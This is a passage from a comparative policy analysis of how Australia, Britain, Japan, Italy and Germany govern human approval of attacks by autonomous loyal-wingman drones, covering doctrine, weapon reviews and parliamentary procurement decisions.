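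This makes a convincing case that early controls are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. Moyes (2019), writing for the British campaign group Article 36, insists that some human involvement must come when people can consider the operational context. Designers and testers work with general types of situation. They can help a weapon recognize airliners, but they cannot know that a particular airliner has diverted around a storm into the closed area.

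A more basic difficulty, which Sanders concedes while broadly supporting the system, is that it largely describes how modern armed forces already buy and use weapons. This makes it easy to understand and adopt, but also easy to adopt without changing anything. Any air force with testers, lawyers and rules of engagement has a system of control in this sense, whether its wingmen need approval for every shot or for none. The system rules anything out only once someone sets the standards for each stage, and Sanders wrote that Australia still had to set them.

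### The dispute in Australia

Two years later the gaps remain, according to The Cove's article, which compares the American, British and NATO formulas for human judgment or oversight and concludes that Australia has not chosen between them in published doctrine. The article calls the 2026 policy the right one, but cites an analysis in *The Conversation* that found it says little about implementation. It describes a commander who has ninety seconds to accept or reject a target recommended by an ally's AI and must invent a procedure on the spot. The article is about targeting in general rather than wingmen, but a battle manager with several Ghost Bats could easily have less than ninety seconds.

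The Law and Future of War Research Group at the University of Queensland had earlier told the parliamentary subcommittee that Defence's AI policy was "confused and convoluted" and that it was unclear who was responsible for it. Naming Accountable Officers answers part of that criticism. The Human Rights Commission went much further, asking for an informed human in the loop who scrutinizes the machine's output and knows about the tendency to trust machines too readily, and for a ban on lethal technology that cannot work that way. *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*, an article in The Strategist by writers from the commission, urged the government to abandon its 2018 view that regulation was premature. SafeGround's campaign primer, *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), objected to the government's insistence on the CCW as the only forum for talks.

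According to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), the Australian government maintained in its 2024 submission to the UN that there is "no express IHL requirement" for human control and that states should first agree on how existing law applies. It has since worked on joint drafts at the CCW with the United States and other allies. Defence cites its layers of control and its legal reviews as safeguards.

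Rain Liivoja, who leads research at the Queensland group, told the subcommittee that existing rules can in principle deal with new technology, although many will need fresh interpretation. Liivoja added that the state would still bear responsibility if no individual had the intent required for a criminal conviction. The subcommittee found this evidence persuasive and sided with Defence, but it asked for better testing, designs that reduce automation bias and training in each system's limits. In 2015, a Senate committee had doubted that existing law and arms control agreements alone should govern autonomous weapons, and had recommended support for an international regulatory regime.

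The subcommittee's finding does not resolve The Cove's complaint, because a law can be adequate even if the officers who must apply it in ninety seconds have no agreed procedure for doing so. Defence is still working on this. It is reviewing its doctrine and has asked its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre to develop ways to monitor compliance with the policy.

### The five questions

1. **Who must judge?** Many people, each at their own stage. An Accountable Officer answers for the capability, but no published rule assigns the engagement authorization to a pilot, a battle manager or a commander. The person might not even be Australian, since American pilots could command Ghost Bats, according to TWZ's *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*.
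2. **At what moment?** Throughout the weapon's life. The last human judgment may come at deployment, if earlier controls have made that lawful.
3. **Does each attack need its own approval?** No published rule requires it. Rules of engagement could impose it for a given operation.
4. **Who reviews the weapon?** Defence conducts its own Article 36 reviews of new and materially modified weapons, and it promises not to deploy one that it cannot use lawfully. The promise gives an adverse legal finding real force, if Defence keeps it.
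5. **Is the rule law, or can someone waive it?** Article 36 and the law of armed conflict bind Australia. The 2026 policy is the department's own, and the department expects to update it. It contains no waiver like the American one, but then it imposes no special approval that anyone would need to waive.

### Cases A and B under the Australian system

Australia's published position would permit case A, in which a person approves an attack on one identified aircraft and the wingman picks the moment of launch. The system of control should address in advance any risk that arises between approval and launch. Engineers could make an approval expire after a set number of seconds, testers could check that the wingman keeps following the right track, and rules of engagement could require a way to call it back. Whether the Ghost Bat will have any of these safeguards is not public.

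As Sanders explains it, the system could also allow Case B, an authorization to attack any hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes. Case B would fit the highest of four levels of autonomy in an Australian Army framework described in evidence to the subcommittee. At that level, a person starts the process and the machine then acts independently. Reviewers would first have to be satisfied that the software's test for "hostile" works in the airspace concerned. They might reasonably accept it over a closed stretch of ocean and reject it beside an airline route. Unlike the American directive, the Australian policy would not require a fixed group of senior officials to agree.

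However, in the *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), Foreign Minister Penny Wong said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines", shortly after warning about AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems. Case B complies if the decision is the commander's choice of the area and the ten minutes, but not if it is the choice of a particular aircraft to shoot down. The policy that Defence issued six months later does not settle which reading is right, and its examples of control models range from a person in the loop to machines teamed with other machines.

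## Britain, Italy and Japan as partners in one fighter program

Under British policy, a commander can exercise human control over a weapon by setting the limits within which it picks its own targets, even if nobody approves each shot. Australia has left this question open. Japan has promised not to develop lethal weapons that work without human involvement, and since June 2025 its Defense Ministry has had a review procedure meant to keep that promise. Italy has published very little on the subject. Britain, Italy and Japan are designing one fighter, but each may well have its own wingmen to fly with it, so pilots in the same formation could be working under different rules.

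### The British rule

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts either real-time supervision by a person or control exercised beforehand by setting the weapon's operating parameters.

The ministry justifies the second form by the need for speed. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. Like the American Phalanx gun, such defences protect the ship that carries them, so they are a weak precedent for wingmen. The policy doesn't explain how far this reasoning applies to an aircraft that flies off to look for enemies.

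Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and, according to its policy, "no intention of developing them". The policy describes unacceptable weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Setting the parameters can count as involvement, so a weapon that picks its own targets can still be acceptable under the policy.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions for the ministry's staff. Its stated goal is "meaningful human control", which people achieve through context-appropriate involvement. American diplomats oppose the phrase "meaningful human control", but Britain accepts preset limits as a way of achieving it, so the two governments permit much the same weapons.

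### What the rule asks of a commander

The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives the fullest explanation of the British standard. It describes human involvement as authorised and qualified people using their judgment, at many points in a system's life, to influence, direct or limit what the system does. How much autonomy is justified depends on context, including the system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks in its behaviour. A fight at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than a fight in a crowded city.

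A British battle manager could therefore work under two different rules in the same week with the same wingman running the same software. Over the open Atlantic, orders might let the aircraft choose targets inside a set area, while over a city they might require approval for every shot.

If a commander wants to use the wingman over the ocean, as in case B, and authorise it to attack any hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes, much of what JSP 936 requires must happen before take-off. Developers must have defined the conditions in which the software works and told the people who will operate it. Someone must have limited the software's behaviour, whether by place, time or function. For each agreed use, the ministry must also be able to state where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the squadron then moves from the ocean to airspace near an airline route, people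 must review how they exercise control.

The commander also needs a reason to trust the software. The directive says it can be impossible to explain why a machine-learning system made a particular decision, and it relies on testing instead. The commander in case B might know how often the software mislabelled aircraft in trials, but not whether it had mislabelled the one it was about to shoot down.

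Unlike Australia's system of control, the British directive gives a starting point for deciding how often the software may be wrong. Where AI replaces people or older software, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall. This test is sensible, but an overall figure can hide a change in the kind of mistake. A wingman could make fewer errors than pilots and still make one that a pilot would almost never make, such as firing on an airliner that was descending with a failed transponder.

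According to the reply to the Lords, people would set parameters, monitor performance and manage the airspace during the flight. If an operational system goes outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires people to take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Under the 2022 policy, nobody should accept responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that their control over it matches the risks, which gives the responsible officer some grounds for refusing.

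Officers don't get a list of acceptable weapons and uses. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a parliamentary question about whether they would receive such operational guidance. Two years later, the cover note to JSP 936 ruled out a list on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. The ministry thinks it much more likely than not that a given concept can be made to comply. This leaves room for good engineering, but it also means that an officer given a doubtful order has a procedure to consult and no clear prohibition to cite.

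As the ministry describes them publicly, British plans keep people closer to the decision than the rule requires. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes a planned "digital targeting web" that would combine data from many sensors and help people decide what to attack. In one invented example, enemy drones approach a British island base. A Royal Navy ship destroys some of them, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat from the rest. The example is reassuring about how the ministry imagines the system, but it doesn't bind whoever writes a wingman's orders.

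### Why Britain declines a definition

In December 2023, after a year's inquiry into AI in weapons, a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane published *Proceed with Caution*. The committee wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, above all in the selection and attack of targets. It also urged the government to define levels of autonomy. A fully autonomous weapon would be one that, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. A partially autonomous weapon would make some decisions itself in those functions.

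The committee made this demand on practical grounds. It argued that Britain could not make meaningful policy, or take a full part in international talks, without defining its terms, and that other states had managed to write flexible definitions. Its members were not disarmament campaigners; Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) complained that they came entirely from the political and security establishment and that their conclusions were hardly radical.

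The government refused, arguing that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning the weapons that fell within it. Enemies, it said, would use such a treaty to restrain Britain while ignoring it themselves. The government also objected that the proposed definitions were based on what a system could do, not on the controls people place on it, so a treaty might ban a weapon for having an autonomous mode that nobody was allowed to use.

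The objection about unused modes is fair, and it matters for wingmen because manufacturers may well build one aircraft with several modes for different customers. But defining autonomous weapons need not lead to banning them. The United States has had a definition since 2012 and uses it to decide which weapons need senior review. American officials must review an aircraft with an unused autonomous mode, and can then approve it. Britain could have adopted the definition for the same purpose and still opposed a treaty.

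The reply leaves out another drawback the definition would have had for Britain. Under the Lords' wording, the wingman in case B is fully autonomous because, once someone has activated it, it finds and attacks targets with no further intervention. Britain has declared that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and the definition would have made that declaration apply to case B. Without the definition, the wingman is acceptable as long as the ministry considers the commander's limits appropriate to the context.

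The declaration therefore rules out much less than a reader would expect, because it excludes only weapons over which nobody has exercised suitable control, and the ministry decides what is suitable. The Lords acknowledged that a minimum level of human involvement is hard to define because it depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and where, when and for how long the system is used. Those factors could still support a rule for one type of aircraft, even if no single rule would fit every weapon.

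### Approval inside the British ministry

British reviews depend on an assessment of risk, whereas American ones depend mainly on the class of weapon. Under JSP 936, a project team must assess the ethical risk of its AI at the start and again when the project changes materially. If the system has several levels of autonomy, the team must analyse the impact of each, so it would have to examine both case A and case B for a wingman that could fly both. The risk rating then determines who must approve the project.

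| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body with oversight of the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The individual service or organisation, which can delegate the decision |

AI that helps to deliver a strike gets "special attention", but a project goes to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if its residual risk is high enough. Residual risk is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team confident in an armed wingman's geographical limits and target recognition could therefore rate it as a moderate risk, and the Royal Air Force could then approve it without a minister seeing it. A team less sure of the same safeguards would have to seek approval at a higher level. It would be more cautious to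 decide who reviews a weapon based on what happens if a safeguard fails.

The ministry separately conducts Article 36 legal reviews and expects to repeat them when an update materially changes a weapon. The Lords had asked for published thresholds that would trigger a new review, but the reply did not include any. Australia and the United States also lack published thresholds.

Each service and major organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that proper checks are in place. Its board sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can examine. An outside ethics panel advises the ministry but cannot make decisions, and as of 2022 it had played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons. When the Lords asked the ministry to extend the panel's remit to those weapons, the government answered that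 the remit already covered them.

The directive's "must" is also less strict than it appears. Teams that cannot comply may tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes much of the text as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. The title of the senior officers' report a year later, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), suggests that the work was still at an early stage.

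Ministers want AI in service faster, and the UK Ministry of Defence has set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get it to front-line forces. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030 and describe a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, announced in September. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry applies its policy. JSP 936 already requires teams to demonstrate performance, so their demand is mostly for checks by outsiders, which are not currently possible.

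All of this is policy, which a government can change without a vote. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records two changes of defence secretary and one of prime minister since the start of the summer. The directive provides for a review at least every two years, so one was due in November 2026.

### Japan's promise and its three-stage review

Japan's Defense Ministry published its first AI policy in July 2024. The Decoder reported that, under the policy, Japan has no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons and AI should support human judgment. The policy was also a response to Japan's shrinking population, because the country's military, the Self-Defense Forces, expects to have fewer people to do the same work. Defense Minister Nakatani gave that reason again in June 2025, along with new ways of warfare, when he announced rules for AI in defense equipment,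 according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025).

Japan's Ministry of Defense set out those rules in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). They apply to systems still under development, and The Japan Times expected them to cover "uncrewed combat-support drones", Japanese officials' term for wingmen. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons* describes a three-stage review.

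1. **Risk.** Officials sort projects into higher and lower risk according to how far the AI influences the use of destructive force. Software that selects targets for a missile belongs in the higher group. An armed wingman would be hard to put anywhere else, unless its AI only flew the aircraft and had no part in the attack.
2. **Law and policy.** Officials check that the system could comply with the law and that it is not a lethal weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The ministry will not permit research or development of a weapon that fails this test.
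3. **Technology.** Officials then examine the design. It must make human responsibility clear, and the system has to be dependable enough for its purpose.

The second stage makes the Japanese procedure stricter than the British one on paper. A British team that finds a high risk sends its project to a more senior official, who may approve it, whereas a Japanese project that falls within the prohibition has to stop or change. The Japanese check also comes before the ministry has spent most of the money and before a manufacturer has an aircraft to sell.

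But the people applying the test work for the ministry that wants the aircraft. The Japan Times called objectivity a key challenge for this reason. It added that the review will work only if companies disclose enough about AI they regard as their intellectual property. A reviewer who can't see how a company trained its target-recognition software has little basis for judging when it will fail.

The guideline also covers only research and development. It may not apply to a wingman that Japan bought ready-made from abroad, and it doesn't govern how a pilot or battle manager later uses the aircraft. A system could pass review because a person normally selects its targets, and a commander could then want to use it with less human control in a war. The American directive forbids commanders to go beyond the terms of a weapon's approval. Japan has not published a similar rule for operations, if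 it has one.

How strict the Japanese rule is depends mostly on what "human intervention" means. On a strict reading, a person has to intervene in the choice of each target, which comes close to requiring a person in the loop. On a looser reading, a commander who chooses the area, time and kind of target has already intervened. The wording supports the strict reading better, since the rule forbids a weapon that itself "selects and engages" targets. But Japan has submitted joint drafts in Geneva with Britain and the United States, which would be odd if it thought their policies permitted weapons it considered unacceptable.

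The word "lethal" also limits the promise, because a machine that attacks other machines need not be a lethal weapon in that sense. The English summary of the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025) pictures uses that include destroying enemy uncrewed ground vehicles, as well as carrying supplies and patients. Japan might therefore let a wingman select enemy drones autonomously but require a person to select any crewed aircraft. Software would then have to distinguish the two reliably at long range, perhaps from a radar return alone.

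Tokyo also has reasons to loosen its interpretation. *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (Adnkronos, September 2026) reported on a ministry analysis of the war with Iran, where American forces were using AI to choose targets and means of attack. An official warned that cooperation with the Americans would become difficult if the Self-Defense Forces could not keep up. The ministry still wanted to maintain human involvement while making maximum use of AI. Those aims are compatible as long as a person can approve attacks quickly enough, but if that stops being possible, Tokyo will be more tempted to adopt the looser interpretation.

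### Italy's thin record

Italy has no well-known public counterpart to JSP 936 or the Japanese guideline. No published Italian rule specifies who may authorize a wingman's attack, how long an approval lasts or what the aircraft should do when it loses its link. The European Union's AI Act does not set such rules either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Most of what can be said about Italy comes from its international commitments. As a party to Additional Protocol I, it must review new weapons under Article 36, but it discloses little about how it does so. In the UN talks, it supports the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This implies that Italy considers some of these weapons acceptable under proper limits. It does not show which tier case B would fall into, and a diplomatic position on a future treaty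 does not set operational rules for pilots.

As a NATO member, Italy has also endorsed the alliance's principles for the responsible use of AI. According to The Cove, these call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are useful, but they are as open to interpretation as the similar American wording. An air force could meet them by having a pilot approve every shot, or by having a commander approve a patrol area an hour earlier.

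Italy may have detailed rules of engagement for armed drones, but such rules are normally secret. Italian voters, and foreign companies designing equipment for the same fighter, cannot learn from published documents what those rules require. Britain and Japan, by contrast, have published enough for outsiders to debate specific wording.

### What GCAP has settled

The partners signed GCAP's founding convention in December 2023. It set up the GCAP International Government Organisation, which manages the program from Reading in England and deals with industry for all three governments. The convention covers how the shared project is run, including staff, information and exports, but doesn't set a rule on weapons release. Neither the organisation nor Edgewing, the company designing the aircraft, has published one since.

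Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter together, and each still decides when its pilots may fire. Those rules are in the pilots' orders, but with a wingman, some of the rules have to be in the software. Engineers must decide whether an approval to fire expires, whether a pilot can withdraw it and what the aircraft does when someone jams the link. If the three air forces want different answers, the engineers have to build three versions of the software or one version with settings that each country can change.

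The partners may avoid part of this problem by not sharing wingmen. For *GCAP fighter jet designers push to keep weapons, drone options open*, Kington (2025) spoke to Group Captain Bill Sanders, who leads the requirements team for Britain's Future Combat Air System. This national program includes GCAP and is separate from the European project of the same name. Sanders wanted the fighter to work with any collaborative combat aircraft and to carry any weapon belonging to the three partners, NATO or the United States. He said it should be able to "work with what it finds", but admitted that this would be difficult.

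He argued that a war soon uses up a country's own weapons, so a commander wants to be able to draw on everyone else's. Applying the same reasoning to wingmen is awkward, because a British pilot who can take over whatever drone is available may end up directing one that another country built under a different rule and a different understanding of what an approval covers.

Douglas Barrie, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Kington that he expected Britain, Japan and Italy each to own wingmen as sovereign capabilities. He said they might eventually settle on a shared one, but seemed to be pursuing separate ones for now because that gave them more choice. Events so far fit his view. Japan agreed with the United States in December 2023 to research AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly with its next fighter, and Italy's Leonardo formed a partnership with the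 Turkish drone maker Baykar in 2025.

Cost, however, favors a common standard for connecting wingmen. Jorge Tamarit-Degenhardt, the chief executive of Eurofighter, warned at the same conference that his company could not adapt its fighter to every customer's choice of wingman at once. GCAP's designers will face the same expense of adapting to different wingmen, and a common standard would reduce it. Such a standard would require some agreement on what an order to attack contains, even if the governments never agreed on when to give one.

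Even if each country used its own wingmen, the shared fighter design would still affect control of their weapons. The fighter's displays will determine how much evidence a pilot sees before approving a target, and its data links will determine whether an order to stop gets through. The fighter may also carry software that divides targets among the aircraft. JSP 936 lists task allocation across crewed and uncrewed forces as an example of the AI it covers, so Britain would have to assess that software even if every wingman belonged to another country. Edgewing's current contract is meant to finish the concept phase by early 2028. A requirement to show the pilot the sensor evidence behind a target's label, for example, would be much cheaper to add now than after the design is complete.

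### The five questions

| Question | Britain | Japan | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must judge?** | Authorised people throughout a system's life, with someone ultimately responsible for each agreed use | A person whose responsibility the design must make clear; no published rule chooses between pilot, battle manager and commander | No published rule |
| **At what moment?** | Either when setting the limits or during the attack, depending on context | Not stated; on a strict reading, when the weapon selects a target | No published rule |
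| **Does each attack need its own approval?** | No | Possibly, if "human intervention" means a choice of each target | No published rule |
| **Who reviews the weapon?** | Ministry lawyers, and officials whose seniority rises with the assessed risk | Defense Ministry officials, in three stages during development | The state, under Article 36; the procedure is largely out of public view |
| **Is the rule law, or can someone waive it?** | Policy, which teams can tailor; humanitarian law binds in any case | A ministry guideline, which the ministry can revise; humanitarian law binds in any case | Humanitarian law binds; the NATO principles are a political commitment |

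### Where the partners would part

Case A should cause little trouble. Even the strict reading of Japan's promise allows it, because a person has chosen the target. Britain would want the limits of the approval written down beforehand, and Italy has published nothing that would rule it out. None of the three countries has a public rule on how long an approval should last.

In case B, whether the order fits British policy depends on where the aircraft operates. An order covering ten minutes over a closed stretch of ocean, with tested software and a named person responsible, fits the policy well. The same order beside a busy air route would be much harder to justify, although the policy does not explicitly forbid it. Japan would have to stop the aircraft's development at the second stage of its review if officials read the prohibition strictly, but could let it pass if they considered the commander's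 order sufficient human involvement. How Italy would treat the case is unknown.

On a joint patrol, each country might fly its own wingmen from the same type of fighter. If an enemy jammed the links three minutes into a ten-minute authorization, the British wingman could go on choosing targets for the remaining seven minutes, provided its approval covered the loss of the link. A Japanese wingman built to the strict reading would hold its fire, and the pilots relying on it for protection would need to know that before takeoff.

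## German opposition to autonomous killing and its effect on combat drones

German governments promised for years to oppose weapons that kill without human control, but they never turned the promise into a law or a published rule on who must approve a combat drone's attack. The promise gets its practical force from parliament, the Bundestag, whose budget committee must approve every large arms contract. Disagreement there once delayed the arming of a drone by more than a year. In 2026 the committees took up combat drones again, and this time the known disputes were mostly about money, timing and industry.

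### What the coalition agreements promised

The promise appears in coalition agreements, the programs that German parties negotiate before they govern together. A coalition agreement is not legally binding and lapses when the government ends, but the partners hold each other to it. In 2013 the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to seek a ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. Each of the next three agreements changed that commitment.

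| Agreement | Parties | Autonomous weapons | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CDU/CSU and SPD | Rejects those removed from human control and seeks a worldwide ban | Leaves the arming of a leased drone to a separate Bundestag decision |
| 2021 | SPD, Greens and Free Democrats | Rejects lethal ones completely removed from human control and seeks an international ban | Allows armed drones under binding and transparent conditions |
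| 2025 | CDU/CSU and SPD | No commitment | Lists armed drones among the technologies to promote |

The 2013 wording came closest to a rule on weapons release, because it concerned the decision to use a weapon. The 2018 text dealt only with whether the weapon was still under human control. The 2021 text, which two parties with strong disarmament wings helped to write, added the words "lethal" and "completely". A weapon that someone has confined to one area for ten minutes, and could perhaps recall, is hard to describe as completely removed from human control. The 2021 promise therefore had the same weakness as Britain's declaration that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

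Germany still supports the two-tier approach in the UN talks, so the 2025 omission did not reverse its policy. But the SPD can no longer hold its coalition partner to a shared text when a contract for a combat drone comes up.

### The Heron TP dispute

The Heron TP, an Israeli drone that Germany leased in 2018, is the best evidence that German opposition can stop a weapon. The aircraft could carry missiles, but the lease did not include any. The 2018 coalition agreement called for a thorough legal, constitutional and ethical assessment before the Bundestag decided whether to arm it.

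The Defence Ministry organized public debates in 2020 and considered the assessment complete. In December the SPD's leaders refused to go ahead. Norbert Walter-Borjans, then the party's co-leader, argued that the line between defending soldiers' lives and killing by joystick was very thin, and that the public had not debated it enough. Fritz Felgentreu, the SPD's defence spokesman in parliament, disagreed and resigned from the post.

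A year later the SPD accepted armed drones in the 2021 coalition agreement. The budget committee approved 140 missiles for the Heron TP in April 2022, for about €150 million. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, which made the vote easier, but the party had changed its position before the invasion.

The dispute delayed the missiles by 16 months. It is a weaker precedent for loyal wingmen than it looks, because a crew flies the Heron TP by remote control and decides when to fire. Both sides argued about the crew's distance from the target and how easily governments would use such a weapon, and parliament never had to decide whether software could pick a target.

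### The opponents' arguments

Opponents' moral argument is that killing someone is tolerable, if at all, only when another person has considered that death and takes responsibility for it. Software cannot do this, because it compares sensor data with a pattern and reduces the victim to a match. This objection would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than a pilot.

In Germany the argument against autonomous killing is also constitutional, since Article 1 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would have been treating the innocent people on board as mere objects of a rescue operation for others. Opponents of autonomous weapons extend this reasoning to anyone a machine selects to be killed.

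The extension is open to doubt. The case concerned passengers in peacetime, not enemy pilots in a war. Under the law that the court struck down, the defence minister would have given the order to shoot. That human decision did not save the law, because the court objected to what the state would do to the passengers, whoever decided it. The ruling supports a strong duty to protect an airliner from a wingman's missile, but doesn't show that the Basic Law requires a person to approve each attack on a military aircraft.

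A second constitutional argument concerns the Bundestag, which must normally approve armed deployments abroad under a 1994 ruling by the same court. Opponents of the armed Heron TP feared that members would approve deployments more readily if no German crew could be shot down. However, such a mandate covers a whole operation and does not help decide what a pilot may delegate during it.

Opponents also argue that humanitarian law presupposes human judgment, but the German version adds little to the wider legal debate.

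Antimilitarist groups have applied these objections to FCAS. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a research group in Tübingen, describes the planned system as a stealthy fighter surrounded by swarms of armed and unarmed drones, all connected by software. A pilot cannot follow every aircraft in a swarm, so the more drones fly with each fighter, the stronger the pressure to let software choose targets. This is a better argument against delegating that choice in FCAS than any made in the Heron TP dispute, where one crew controlled one aircraft.

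### The case for armed drones and fewer limits

The air force argued first that arming the Heron TP would protect German soldiers on the ground. If insurgents ambushed a patrol, the crew of an unarmed drone could watch the attack but had to wait for an allied jet to stop it. Eva Högl, the SPD politician who was then parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, supported arming the drone for the same reason. Supporters added that a drone can watch a place for hours, which gives its crew more time to check for civilians than a fighter pilot has on a single pass.

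This argument convinced many people who disliked drones, but it applies less well to a wingman. A Heron TP above a patrol defends people its crew can see, while a wingman sent to bomb an airfield does not protect anyone in that sense, although it does spare a pilot from flying there.

Those who want fewer limits on autonomy argue, as the Americans do, that a drone that needs permission for each shot is useless once Russia has jammed its link. They add that Germany's scruples would give an advantage to an opponent that did not share them. They also note that Germany already owns weapons that can react faster than people, such as Patriot batteries, which have an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles.

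The point about jamming is strong, but the Patriot, like the American Phalanx gun, is a weak precedent for a wingman. Most supporters of the armed Heron TP also did not ask for software that selects targets. They argued that parliament could safely agree because the crew would decide whether to fire. A politician who now wants to go further cannot claim that the 2022 vote settled the matter.

### How the limit can reach an aircraft

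A political objection changes an aircraft only if someone writes it into a requirement, a contract or an order. The German Defence Ministry acts first, because it sets out what the aircraft must be able to do. "A human must decide on lethal force" is too vague for engineers. Like GCAP's designers, they need rules on displays, on when approvals expire and on what happens when the link to the aircraft is lost. The ministry seldom publishes requirements in this detail.

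The government needs the consent of parliament's budget committee for defence contracts above €25 million, and the committee often attaches conditions in a *Maßgabebeschluss*. *Germany's Defence Procurement*, from the defence news service Großwald, describes this threshold as the choke point for German rearmament money. On 4 November 2026 the committee cleared six such contracts worth almost €1.5 billion in a single sitting, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Members who deal with that many contracts at once can insist on a simple principle, but they will struggle to examine how a wingman's software labels its targets.

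The last step is the rules of engagement, which can require a person to approve every shot even if the aircraft could fire without approval. A commander can change these rules far more quickly than engineers can modify the aircraft.

### Remote carriers on paper

German ministers and generals have repeatedly said that a person will decide whether FCAS uses lethal force, and an ethics panel has worked on how engineers might design for that. The official documents contain much less about human control.

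The budget committee's largest FCAS vote came on 23 June 2021. It approved research phases that were to run until 2027 and cost Germany almost €4.5 billion, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. SLDinfo reports that the approval came with conditions and interprets them as showing that the Bundestag wanted close political control of the program. Neither account establishes that any condition covered weapons release by remote carriers, so the vote is poor evidence that Germany limited it.

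A Bundestag paper (2024) containing members' questions about FCAS and the government's reply lists the remote carrier as one of seven fields of development, alongside the fighter, its engine and the combat cloud. The fields divide the industrial work, and each has a lead company and partners. When the joint fighter project collapsed in June 2026, the three countries planned to continue the other six fields, including remote carriers, Janes reported.

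No published German document states that a person must approve each attack by a remote carrier, how long an approval lasts, or what happens when the link fails. The ministry may have settled these points in secret requirements, but voters and allies planning to fly alongside can judge only from the speeches.

### What parliament approved in 2026

Parliament made its first large decision of the year on weapons of this kind in February, when the budget committee approved €540 million for loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they have a target and then fly into it. Großwald's *Signal No. 2 · Bundestag loitering-munition* (2026) reports initial orders of about €270 million each with two German companies, Helsing and Stark, within a framework of up to €4.4 billion. The government has to return to the committee for each further order.

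Helsing has advertised its HX-2 munition as able to find and attack targets without a continuous data link, while a person stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. That is much closer to autonomous killing than anything the Heron TP can do. Yet according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the main condition was that a committee kept a veto over the scale of the purchase, and Greens publicly objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Members may have discussed target selection behind closed doors, but the purchase was still approved.

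Germany probably did not buy wingmen in July, although Aviation Week's *Germany Green-Lights Responsive Launch Demo, CCA And Laser Efforts* reported that legislators had signed off on a "highly anticipated CCA procurement". The defence committee's agenda for 8 July, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026), lists the space launch and the laser from that headline, but only one contract for combat aircraft. The contract's title describes a development project, the first stage of a "Combat Fighter System of System Nucleus" (CFSN) within FCAS.

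Table.Media's *FCAS air defense system* (2025) had reported the previous November that Berlin was planning a national project of this type, with uncrewed aircraft to complement the Eurofighter and the American F-35. The July vote therefore funded German work on a system that wingmen could join, but did not choose the aircraft. Companies were still competing to supply it in August.

The title gives no information about weapons release, and it was not publicly clear what the project included. On 21 July, two weeks after the committee had dealt with the contract, Weidel and Chrupalla (2026) formally asked the government which components CFSN includes, what they can do, how many stages will follow and whether the project will replace FCAS. Weidel and Chrupalla lead the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, in parliament. If they had to ask what the system consists of, the public could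 not have judged how people would control it.

### The competing aircraft

The air force wants wingmen partly because its Tornado strike aircraft are due to retire in 2030 (Barton, 2026, *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Germany*). It hoped to have the first ones by 2029. The head of the German arms company Rheinmetall has said Germany could need around 400 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

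Boeing and Rheinmetall offered Germany the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Jennings (2026) reports in *ILA 2026* that they presented the Block 3 version at the Berlin air show in June, by which time earlier versions had flown more than 150 test sorties. According to Großwald's *Australia Pitches MQ-28A Ghost Bat to Germany*, Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, had also suggested a government-to-government sale, which would have moved part of the risk of late delivery to Australia.

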